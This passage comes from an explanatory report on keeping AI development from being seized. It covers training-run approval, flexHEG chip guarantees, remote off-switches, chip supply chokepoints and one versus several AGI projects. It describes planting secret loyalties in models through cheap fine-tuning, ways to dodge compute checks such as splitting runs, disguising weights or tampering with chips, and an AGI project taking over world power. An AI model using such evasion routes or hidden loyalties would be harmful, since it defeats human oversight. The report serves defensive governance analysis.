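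Under Amodei's proposals, outside evaluators would supply evidence, but the government would decide whether to block. That leaves one control point, compared with five in the procedure above, and carries the same risk as the captured licensing board described earlier. A strict legal test for refusal would limit the abuse. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports on a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained. The draft would allow blocking only for models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But officials would struggle to show that a model meets such a high bar before it has been trained, so the test suits releases better than training runs.

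The waiting period would slow development less than its length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated it using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, because researchers kept working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which delayed superintelligence by 37 days in the same simulation. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

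A wait might still help against seizure, because evaluators would have two or three months to examine a model before it can influence its successor. If someone has planted a secret loyalty, that is the best time to find it. But Anthropic's version covers only research that makes future models more capable, so it would not stop an executive from using the new model for hacking or political strategy on the first day.

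David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that a large laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if it sells one family of models, but start-ups and businesses that use many small custom models can't.

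A threshold based on operations addresses most of that concern. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can afford this can also afford a review, while a business that adapts a small model stays far below the threshold. The drawback is that the threshold exempts small models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry safety advocates.

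The charge of capture is harder to answer when it concerns who writes and applies the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. If leading companies supplied most of the reviewers, they could delay a competitor's run for months while appearing to be careful, so no developer should be one of the parties that approve a rival's run.

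According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks said in September that he would rather rely on product liability than on approvals. Amodei wants both liability and approvals, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability may make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but it provides no remedy against a group that has taken over the courts.

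Congress has passed none of this. A bipartisan House draft in June would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the prospects of regulation, although Stanton expects resistance from the White House (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

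Even a good law works mainly by punishment. It raises the penalty *C* in the earlier inequality but does not change the prize *V*, because an executive who trains a model illegally still has the model.

### A lock in the scheduling software

Large data centres use a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips. An operator could set it to reject any job above a certain size that lacks three valid signatures. This rule requires no new hardware. It would stop a rogue research team, and a chief executive who wanted a secret run would need an administrator's help to get around it.

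But the administrators can replace the scheduler, and they work for the chief executive. The signers can ask for attestations showing which software is running. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing signed records of how a model was trained. Such a record, they note, can show what a developer did with the chips but can't prevent the developer from running other software on them. They think this might be enough within one country, where a large effort to defeat the checks would be hard to hide, but probably not between rival states.

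Firmware, the low-level code inside a device, can enforce approval more strongly. Many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer could issue a version that stops working unless the chip regularly receives permission. An attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to defeat this by disturbing its voltage as it checks the signature. As with enclaves, the manufacturer's signing key becomes a control point.

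### A lock in the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would build the approval rule into the hardware. Petrie and Aarne's design, written for ARIA, a British government research funder, adds two main components to an AI chip.

The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors an AI chip, checks the chip's work against the rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. The certificate lets developers prove that they followed a rule without showing anyone their model. The processor's design would be public, so countries that distrust its maker could compare randomly chosen devices with the plans. It can be much less powerful than the chip it monitors because it only needs to repeat a random sample of the calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can keep up with one of them. If each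 step has a 1 in 192 chance of being checked, a developer who misreports 1,000 steps has a 99.5% chance of getting caught.

The other component is the secure enclosure, a case that protects the hardware from tampering. The simpler kind shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. The stronger kind, like the later nuclear locks, destroys what it protects. Drilling through the fine wire mesh in the case changes the mesh's electrical properties, which triggers a voltage surge that ruins the chip. Cooling makes this difficult, because one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that carries the heat away has to pass through the case or touch it. Petrie and Aarne think a powerful state could probably break the best existing enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per chip.

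A guarantee processor is easy to fool if it relies only on data reported by the rest of the machine. In the strongest version of the design, it therefore controls an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions to reach the chip. The interlock encrypts all data leaving the chip, and only approved chips have the keys to read it. This can confine a run to the 100,000 chips in the declaration. The network card is a promising place for an interlock because data centre operators can already replace it with one from another company. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting a chip's ordinary network traffic would take computing equal to about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's capacity, or about 3% for the much faster links between neighbouring chips.

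The interlocks can also count the operations used to produce a model. Each interlock keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and attaches the list to any data it sends. The receiving interlock keeps the higher figure for each chip, which avoids counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If the interlocks passed only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. A list for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes. When the total reaches the approved limit, the interlocks can stop passing data until the signers approve more.

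### What it would cost and when it could be ready

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research effort would need $10 million to $100 million to produce a working version. That is cheap compared with a single frontier training run. Their figures for its parts total about 40 to 90 person-years, mostly for the guarantee processor and for software that describes a chip's work precisely enough to check. They don't give a firm cost per chip, but they guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate a 1–2% increase, or 5% if regulations required it.

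Time is a bigger problem. If the parts can be fitted to existing chips, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment in two to four years. If chip makers have to build them in, the design changes take one to four years, and older chips remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish the changeover between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, before most of the planned data centres were built.

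In April 2025, a prototype already measured chips' power use, and IBM and a company called Private Machines sold devices with the highest American rating for tamper resistance, though those devices protect cryptographic keys rather than AI chips. No complete flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is known to have run in a frontier data centre since then. For the next few years, approval of training runs will have to rely on laws and software.

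### Runs that stay below the threshold

A developer can try to avoid review by splitting one large run into several small ones. The first run stops just below the threshold, and the second starts from the first run's weights. A law can count all the operations behind a model toward the threshold, but a dishonest developer can claim that the runs are unrelated.

With flexHEG, the chips would count the operations, so the developer would have to disguise the earlier weights as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose that interlocks record a fingerprint of all incoming data, and that the data wait unless an auditor confirms that people produced it. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a wait of three months, someone who built up a 10^27 run in pieces would need at least 30 months. The auditor's test already looks dated, though, because developers now routinely train on text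 that other models wrote. A better rule would let such text in and add the operations that produced it to the count.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction brings in more developers and gives the signers more work. A threshold is meant to pick out the few runs that deserve a costly review, and it does this well only if regulators revise it often.

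Fine-tuning is a more serious gap because it takes little computing. If planting a secret loyalty in the model from the earlier example took a thousandth of the original operations, it would use 5 × 10^23, which is 1/200 of a 10^26 threshold. California's law counts fine-tuning together with the original training, which closes the gap in principle. But if approval depended on that total, every small adjustment to a large model would need three outside signatures, and a company may make dozens of adjustments in a week.

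The signers could instead approve each new version before it reaches customers or does important work inside the company, leaving staff free to fine-tune on isolated machines. An undeclared training stage added after the final tests would change the weights, and therefore the fingerprint, so the new version would lose the approval. A stage added before the tests is harder to catch. Petrie and Aarne hope that guarantee processors will eventually detect what kind of training a chip is doing, but they list this among the more difficult checks yet to be developed. None of this helps with models whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune those on their own chips.

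### Changing a live model's instructions

An approval rule that applies only above a threshold of training operations does not cover changes to a model's system prompt, because those changes require no training. In February 2025, users of the chatbot Grok found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an employee who he said had made the change without asking anyone.

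Three months later, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, breaking company policy and bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

By this account, xAI already required review, but the software did not enforce the rule. The service could instead refuse to load any prompt without two signatures. Emergencies need an exception, because a faulty prompt can keep doing harm until it is replaced. One person could be allowed to restore the last approved prompt, while a new prompt would still need two signatures. Someone who gained control of that person could then restore only text that others had already approved.

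The signatures would have to cover more than the prompt. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a change to other software that fed text to the model. The change had been active for 16 hours. Requiring two employees to sign also doesn't restrain their employer. Publishing the prompts helps with that, as long as outsiders can confirm that the published text is what the model reads. An attestation from the machines that run the service could provide that confirmation.

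### Who holds the key that changes the rules

FlexHEG rules have to be changeable, because thresholds go out of date and software has flaws. The most serious objection to the design is that whoever can sign an update controls every chip that accepts it. Someone who seized that power would gain more than by seizing any company or data centre. They could exempt their own chips and slow or stop everyone else's. Since the guarantee processor may be able to read the chip's memory, a malicious update might even help them copy model weights.

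Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip store the public keys of *n* parties and accept an update only if *k* of them have signed it. Changing one number within a fixed range might require a simple majority, while rewriting the whole system might require a much larger one.

How well this works depends almost entirely on how independent the parties are. Suppose ten developers each control chips worth 100 to a captor, and an attack on any one developer has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain from attacking one developer is then 10. A single update key for all their chips is worth 1,000. Under a 5-of-9 rule, with the capture risks calculated earlier, the expected gain from attacking that key is only 0.9 if the parties are independent, but 10.5 if a tenth of each party's risk comes from a common cause. In the second case, attacking the key has a slightly higher expected gain than attacking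 one developer, and a successful attack would be ten times as damaging.

The protection also depends on what an update can change. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the list of approved signers, which is useful if a party loses its key or a government falls. But an attacker who obtained five signatures once could then remove the other parties and keep control permanently. Changes to the list should therefore require nearly all the signatures and take effect only after a delay, so the other parties have time to object.

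If chip owners don't have to install updates, neither a captor nor a lawful majority can force new rules on them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could need a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. Whoever issues the licences could then disable chips remotely by withholding new licences. Three-month licences would let owners ignore a new rule for up to three months, but would also give them up to three months to resolve a dispute before their chips stopped.

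To limit the damage further, chips could be guaranteed to run at reduced speed under basic rules that no update can revoke. Someone who seized control could then slow other people's chips but never stop them. However, nobody could repair a security flaw in those rules without the owners' cooperation. The reduced speed would also be hard to choose, because it must be low enough for the approval rule to matter but high enough to protect the owners.

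Signatures protect the chips only if the guarantee processor checks them, and a manufacturer could build in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly bypass the rules. They think this would be affordable even if it raised the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10%. But like the Thor missile, this is a 2-of-2 arrangement, and a bloc that had hidden a fault in its own processors could shut down the other's chips along with its own.

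A divided key is much safer than a single one, but an attacker who captures it still controls every chip. Separate keys for different countries or groups of owners would reduce what an attacker gains from each key. If the chips in the earlier example had ten separate update keys, each under a 5-of-9 rule with the same common cause, the expected gain from attacking one key would fall from 10.5 to about 1. But governments would have to adopt each new rule ten times, and some might refuse. Such a refusal could defeat a rule that limits the largest training runs, so governments that want one worldwide limit would have to accept a key that is more valuable to attackers.

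## Data centres and chips: dispersal, remote disabling and supply

Someone who takes over a data centre gets a building, a power supply and perhaps 100,000 chips. The owner can make the seizure less valuable by keeping most of its chips in other countries, using chips that stop unless outsiders keep approving their work, or letting outsiders disable the chips.

### Spreading the chips

Dispersal does more to stop a captor from training a model than from running a finished one. The training run described earlier takes 145 days on 100,000 chips. If the developer spreads those chips evenly over ten countries, a government that seizes the chips on its territory would need almost four years for the same run. But one copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, so the 10,000 seized chips could run hundreds of copies at once, which is ample for a small group that wants help with hacking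 or planning a coup.

Dispersal also protects against sabotage, since bombing one of ten equal sites destroys only a tenth of the chips. However, spreading the sites across countries helps only if different people control them. If one American company operates all ten, an order from the US government or a hacker in the company's network may reach every site. Each extra site also gives thieves another place to steal the weights.

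### Chips that need fresh permission

Outsiders may be unable to disable a seized data centre by remote command, because soldiers in the building can unplug the network before the command reaches the chips. But if the chips need regular permission to keep working, unplugging the network makes them stop sooner.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how to build an off-switch into a chip. The chip has an allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence raises the allowance by a set amount, each authorised operation lowers it by one, and essential circuits halt when it reaches zero. Someone who seizes the chip can therefore use only the remaining allowance, which is at most one day of computing if the owner adds one day's worth at a time. If they move the chip to another building, they lose even that, because switching it off resets the allowance to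 zero.

The design scatters many small security blocks across the chip, because a single circuit that checked licences would be an obvious target for a skilled engineer. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as addition or passing messages. One faulty part can spoil a whole calculation, so an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

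A broken cable or a fault at the licensing office also stops the lawful owner's chips, so the size of the allowance involves the same trade-off as the length of a training permit.

### Nine switches or nine owners

MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in case the United States seized the data centres.

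The plan doesn't specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If one could, the United States would have to stop all eight of the others from acting. But an attacker would need to capture only one of the nine governments to shut down the whole project. If each has an independent 10% chance of being captured, there is a 61% chance that at least one will be. If any three of the eight other members had to agree instead, the chance that an attacker captures enough of them would fall to about 4%, and the United States would still have to hold back six of the eight to save its chips.

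MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept kill switches in foreign hands. In a footnote, he credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder variant, in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The number of chips a defecting host keeps would then depend on who owns the chips on its soil. The table is for a hypothetical project with a million chips, half of them in the United States, and kill switches that work.

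| Arrangement | Chips the United States keeps after seizing its half | What an attacker who captures one other government can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| No switches | 500,000 | Only what that country hosts |
| Any founder can disable everything | None | All million |
| Any three of the other eight can disable everything | None | Only what that country hosts |
| Each founder can destroy its own chips, and the others own 200,000 of those in the United States | 300,000 | That country's own chips and any others it hosts |
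| Each founder can destroy its own chips and keeps them at home | 500,000 | That country's own chips |

If every country keeps its chips at home, the United States would lose no chips by defecting under Finnveden's variant. A small member could still destroy its own chips before an invader could use them. For the variant to restrain the United States, the other members have to keep many of their chips there, where American soldiers could try to cut the owners' connection to them.

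Letting each country destroy only its own chips limits accidents and blackmail much better than a switch that any founder can use. If an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding against each government, it can destroy 10% of the chips on average, compared with 61% if any one founder can disable them all. But members may hesitate and wait for another to go first, because a country that destroys its own chips loses an expensive asset and weakens its position in the crisis. A switch that disables chips until their owners agree to restart them would be a more believable threat, because the country using it wouldn't lose its chips permanently.

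Neither arrangement covers chips outside the project. American cloud companies own millions of chips, and a government that had copied the unencrypted weights could run the model on those chips. The switches therefore work only if the weights are also strongly protected or the same rules cover every large stock of chips in the country.

### Chipmaking machines with a remote shutoff

The nearest existing example of this kind of remote disabling is in chip factories. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest transistors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is their biggest buyer. In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that the two companies could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reassured the Dutch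 government that it could do this, and the government had run simulations of an invasion.

The report relied on anonymous sources, both companies declined to comment, and neither has publicly demonstrated a shutoff. An invader might also cut the connection before anyone sent the command. But cutting it would not remove the need for ASML's spare parts. An EUV machine needs so much upkeep that it soon stops working without them, according to the longer version of the report on TechCentral.

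Taiwanese officials have relied on this argument for years. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg", Taiwan News reported. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, thought the factories would fail without real-time connections to the outside world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*.

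They are probably right about the long run. In the short run, an invader could strip some machines for parts to keep others going, and would also have any finished chips in the warehouses.

### A threat to destroy the factories

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed a harsher way to make Taiwan's factories worthless to an invader. They believe China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they want to convince China's leaders that the island would not be worth having. They mainly suggest that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's factories. Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020, so the loss would have crippled its high-tech industries during a war. They also propose sanctions, refuge abroad for Taiwanese engineers, preparations for guerrilla war, and missiles aimed at chip factories on the mainland.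 They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded.

A threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invades is hard to make believable. Once an invasion has begun, the threat has already failed to deter it, and carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy as well as China's. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest a mechanism that destroys the factories automatically once an invasion is confirmed. This would make the threat believable, but the mechanism could go off by mistake. If the chance of that were 1% each year, it would be 18% over 20 years.

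Even a believable threat may not matter much to China. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast on the proposal, agrees with the Air Force analyst Eric Chan that losing the chips would be a minor loss compared with the rest of the war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, and a war would probably end them. Cliff adds that China already trades and travels freely with Taiwan, so its leaders' gains from unification would be almost entirely symbolic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan before chips existed and would still want it if it were poor and agrarian.

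The threat may also harm the people it is meant to protect. In March 2023 China's foreign minister accused the United States of secretly planning "the destruction of Taiwan", and the Council on Foreign Relations worries that such talk weakens Taiwanese people's trust in America and their will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's army needs advanced chips for its missiles.

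Both articles recommend withholding technology instead of blowing up the factories. This seems clearly better, because it leaves the factories intact for a government that might later recover them and doesn't require Taiwan to destroy its most valuable industry. It would be no better than demolition at deterring a leader who wants the island for its own sake, but it would deny that leader most of the chips. McKinney and Harris themselves later told ChinaTalk, in *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, that they wanted as many layers of deterrence as possible, and they treated Taiwan's chip industry as only one of several reasons for China to hold back.

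The objection about motives is weaker for AI data centres. China's leaders would see TSMC as a bonus of taking Taiwan, whereas a president who seized an AI project's data centres would want the AI itself. Disabling the chips would remove most of the reason for seizing the data centres.

### The switch as a prize

Anyone who can disable chips to stop a coup can also disable them for money or to hurt a rival. In 2024, researchers suggested building kill switches into AI chips. Whitwam warned in *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* that the switches could attract hackers and let repressive governments shut down projects they disliked. At the price assumed earlier, ten million idle chips would cost their owners $480 million a day, so whoever controlled a switch for all of them could demand a large ransom.

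Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, publicly opposes kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips do not have them and should not, because they would help hackers and hostile actors. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since foreign customers may refuse to buy chips that the US government could turn off.

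Reber's argument is convincing against a single switch that could disable every chip a manufacturer sells. Such a switch would be as tempting a target as a single flexHEG update key, and hospitals and banks would depend on it as much as AI developers would. The argument is weaker against a reversible switch that covers only one project's data centres and requires several governments to act together. Someone who seized that switch could still delay the project, but could not use it to threaten the rest of the economy.

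### Tracking chips instead of disabling them

The US Congress is close to passing a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts any of several methods, including periodic inspections and electronic location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that regularly scheduled inspections would give smugglers time to hide the evidence.

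A trusted server can check electronically roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. Repeating the check from several servers can narrow down the location.

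The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

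Congressional leaders plan to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They also plan to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, and the text could appear within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). China's government had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

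Tracking chips' locations would help against smugglers but would do little against the seizures that most concern MacAskill. If a president or a rogue executive takes over a data centre, the chips don't move, so they still pass every location check.

### Why so few companies make the chips

The supply of new chips is a control point. Designing, making and packaging an advanced AI chip require different skills, and a few companies dominate each stage.

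ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million, and by May 2024 ASML had shipped just over 200 of them. The machine produces EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. It directs the light with mirrors so precise that ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, to make them.

About 90% of the most advanced chips came from Taiwan in 2024, nearly all from TSMC. The share is probably a little lower now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. New factories cost tens of billions of dollars. A company that makes more chips also learns sooner how to avoid defects, so customers have good reason to stay with the leader. American factories' share of all chips fell from 37% in 1990 to 13% in 2010. In 2022 Congress approved $52.7 billion to help reverse the decline.

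Packaging joins the processor to fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of the packaging for AI chips, largely in Taiwan, so a processor made in Arizona may still have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use it.

Design is the least concentrated stage. Google, Amazon and AMD offer alternatives to Nvidia's chips. But TSMC makes most of those chips too, so a developer that buys from four designers may still depend on one manufacturer.

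| Stage | What a captor could do, and how soon | What a captor could not do | Time to build a second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Cut off service at once, which would stop many machines within weeks or months | Make chips, or build new machines without foreign parts | Ten years or more |
| Advanced manufacturing | Stop deliveries at once and keep any finished chips | Keep the factories running for long without foreign suppliers | Four to five years |
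| Packaging | Stop finished AI chips within weeks, including those with processors made elsewhere | Make processors or memory | Two to three years |
| Design | Withhold new designs at once, and send altered software to chips that accept it | Manufacture chips | Alternatives exist, though a new design takes two or three years |

These times are rough estimates from recent projects. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes in 2006 to machines in mass production. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started mass production there in late 2024, using methods it had already mastered. The packaging company Amkor broke ground on an Arizona plant in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. A country starting without experienced companies would take longer, though AI may speed up the engineering. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025),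 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes among its open research questions how long a country would need to make its own AI chips.

A second supplier reduces the payoff of blocking chip supply because it limits how long the shortage lasts. If replacing TSMC's output takes four and a half years, a captor can use the shortage to extract concessions for that long, but would have only six months if other factories could take over by then. Keeping spare factories ready would be very expensive, so a stockpile of chips may be a cheaper way to survive a short interruption.

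But concentration also gives other countries leverage over a government that seizes an AI project. MacAskill suggests that the countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or EUV machines if the United States tried to develop AGI alone. The more the United States can make for itself, the weaker that threat becomes. A cut-off would also take effect slowly, because chips remain useful for frontier work for about three to four years, so it would do little to stop a government that expected to win within months using the chips it already had.

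## Several developers and shared access to AI

Cutting off new chips could take years to weaken someone who has seized an AI developer, but rival developers with comparable systems could resist immediately. If their models can find the same software flaws and detect the same political schemes, whoever seized the developer has little advantage over opponents.

### How far ahead the captured system is

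A captor's advantage depends mainly on the captured system's lead over others. Suppose AI systems double in effectiveness every six months, and someone seizes the leading developer, which is three months ahead of four equal rivals. The captured system is then about 1.4 times as effective as each of the others. If we use effectiveness in place of effort in Tullock's contest formula, the captor beats all four together about 26% of the time.

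If AI takes over the research and progress becomes eight times as fast, the same three months contain two years of progress at the old speed. The captured system is then 16 times as effective as each rival, and the captor wins 80% of the time. Forethought expects a change of this kind.

The formula overstates the rivals' strength by assuming that they all join forces. It also leaves out abilities that are dangerous even without a lead over rivals. If a model can design a disease that nobody can treat, the threat remains even if others have equally good models.

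For now, no company stays far ahead for long. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had held first place on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of science questions. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed ones.

Comparisons of public models leave out unreleased ones. Someone who seizes a company also gets its next model, which staff may already be using. If the company is two months ahead in public and has made another four months of progress in-house, whoever seizes it is six months ahead of everyone who relies on public models. Rival companies have unreleased models too, but most auditors, legislators and journalists have access only to public ones.

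A government could limit how far the leading developer gets ahead of others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests making the leading developer sell cheap access to models close to its best. It would also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for better methods. If developers use four times as many operations each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a factor of ten is a lead of about 11 months. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same rule limits the lead to about five weeks, so it adapts better than a fixed delay would. But each sale of the weights creates another place they could be stolen from. Someone who seized the leading developer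 could also stop the sales, so the rule limits only the lead at the moment of seizure.

If one developer has a large enough lead, seizing it could be worth almost everything. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government by automating the economy, raising its own army and disarming other states before they could react. The note calls this speculative but finds no evidence that rules it out. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, it is more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others.

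### One project or several

Governments could also eliminate rival developers by merging them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a project like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

Forethought's coups report argues against concentrating AI development in a single project. A project without competitors has no commercial reason to share its best systems, so its leaders would probably keep them to themselves. It would also know far more than outsiders about how to plant and detect secret loyalties. Outsiders couldn't audit it properly, and its own audits would rely on AI systems that might be disloyal. If there are several developers, one company's models can monitor another's in sensitive work. Relying on a single developer also means that the same hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect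 every AI system the government and the armed forces use.

Davidson and Hadshar add, in their note on a single Western project, that a president has too little attention for five companies to all be close to the White House. A single project could be that close, and would then be less able to resist a president who misused it.

Some arguments for merging AI developers are about safety. Competing developers have a reason to skimp on tests, because whoever stops to run them may fall behind. A single project could pool the companies' chips and get far enough ahead of China to pause at the most dangerous stage, when AI has matched people but not yet far surpassed them. Spies would have fewer security systems to try to breach, and the government could help guard the ones that remained. Each additional developer also adds to the chance that somebody builds a system nobody can control. If each of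 five developers independently has a 2% chance of building one, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%.

These benefits may be smaller than they look. China might merge its own projects in response, and American leaders who had justified their merger as part of a race would find it hard to stop. A bigger prize would attract earlier and more determined thieves, as the contest models predict. Governments can also regulate several companies, or help protect them, without merging them. The developers all face the same unsolved technical problem, so their chances of losing control are probably not independent, and merging them would remove less of that risk than the 10% figure suggests.

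Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they stress that they are very unsure. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI with goals of its own below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could reasonably prefer one project that can pause. But as with MacAskill's plan, a lead long enough for a year's pause also gives anyone who seizes the project a year without serious opposition.

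### Conditions for a single project

If a government merges the developers anyway, Forethought wants it to work through contracts with private companies where possible and to let several organisations sell access to the results. Legislative committees, courts and, preferably, allied countries would oversee the project. Its rules would forbid using AI to benefit a person or party, and no official could make major decisions alone. In a stricter version, the project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and competing companies would fine-tune its models and sell them.

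Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on merging but proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. A team separate from the managers would estimate the risk at each stage. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize it.

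These measures would make a single project safer, but its leaders could abandon the rules once they were powerful enough. Competition is harder to abandon, because a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. An international project makes rival governments members, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. As the earlier sections explain, they could do so only if their key shares and chips still worked after the host government had seized the project's buildings.

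### Sharing some abilities more widely than others

Wide access to AI makes a coup harder but raises the risk of proliferation, in which terrorists or hostile states obtain something dangerous. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different abilities.

| Ability | Who should have access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and forecasting | The public where possible, otherwise staff, auditors, every political party and foreign governments | Mostly useful, and most dangerous when only one side has it |
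| Hacking | First the people who protect AI companies, armed forces and other critical systems, then others | Defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them |
| AI research | Employees and auditors | Prevents anyone from planting a loyalty too sophisticated for others to find |
| Weapons design | A limited group that several government bodies oversee | Too dangerous to publish or to leave to one office |

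A simple calculation supports sharing the most dangerous abilities among a few holders. Suppose each holder has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, a coup works only if every holder joins, and each has a 1% chance of leaking the ability. Going from one holder to three cuts the risk of a coup from 10% to 0.1% and raises the risk of a leak from 1% to 3%. Going from three to ten cuts the risk of a coup by less than another 0.1 percentage points but raises the risk of a leak to almost 10%. The first two extra holders account for nearly all the reduction in coup risk, provided that any one holder could actually stop the others.

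That condition may fail if the holders have the same model but very different numbers of chips. An auditor who can run ten copies of the model will struggle to keep up with an executive who can run a million. Forethought says trusted outsiders should get the same level of access as the company's executives and the head of state, and this access would have to include computing power.

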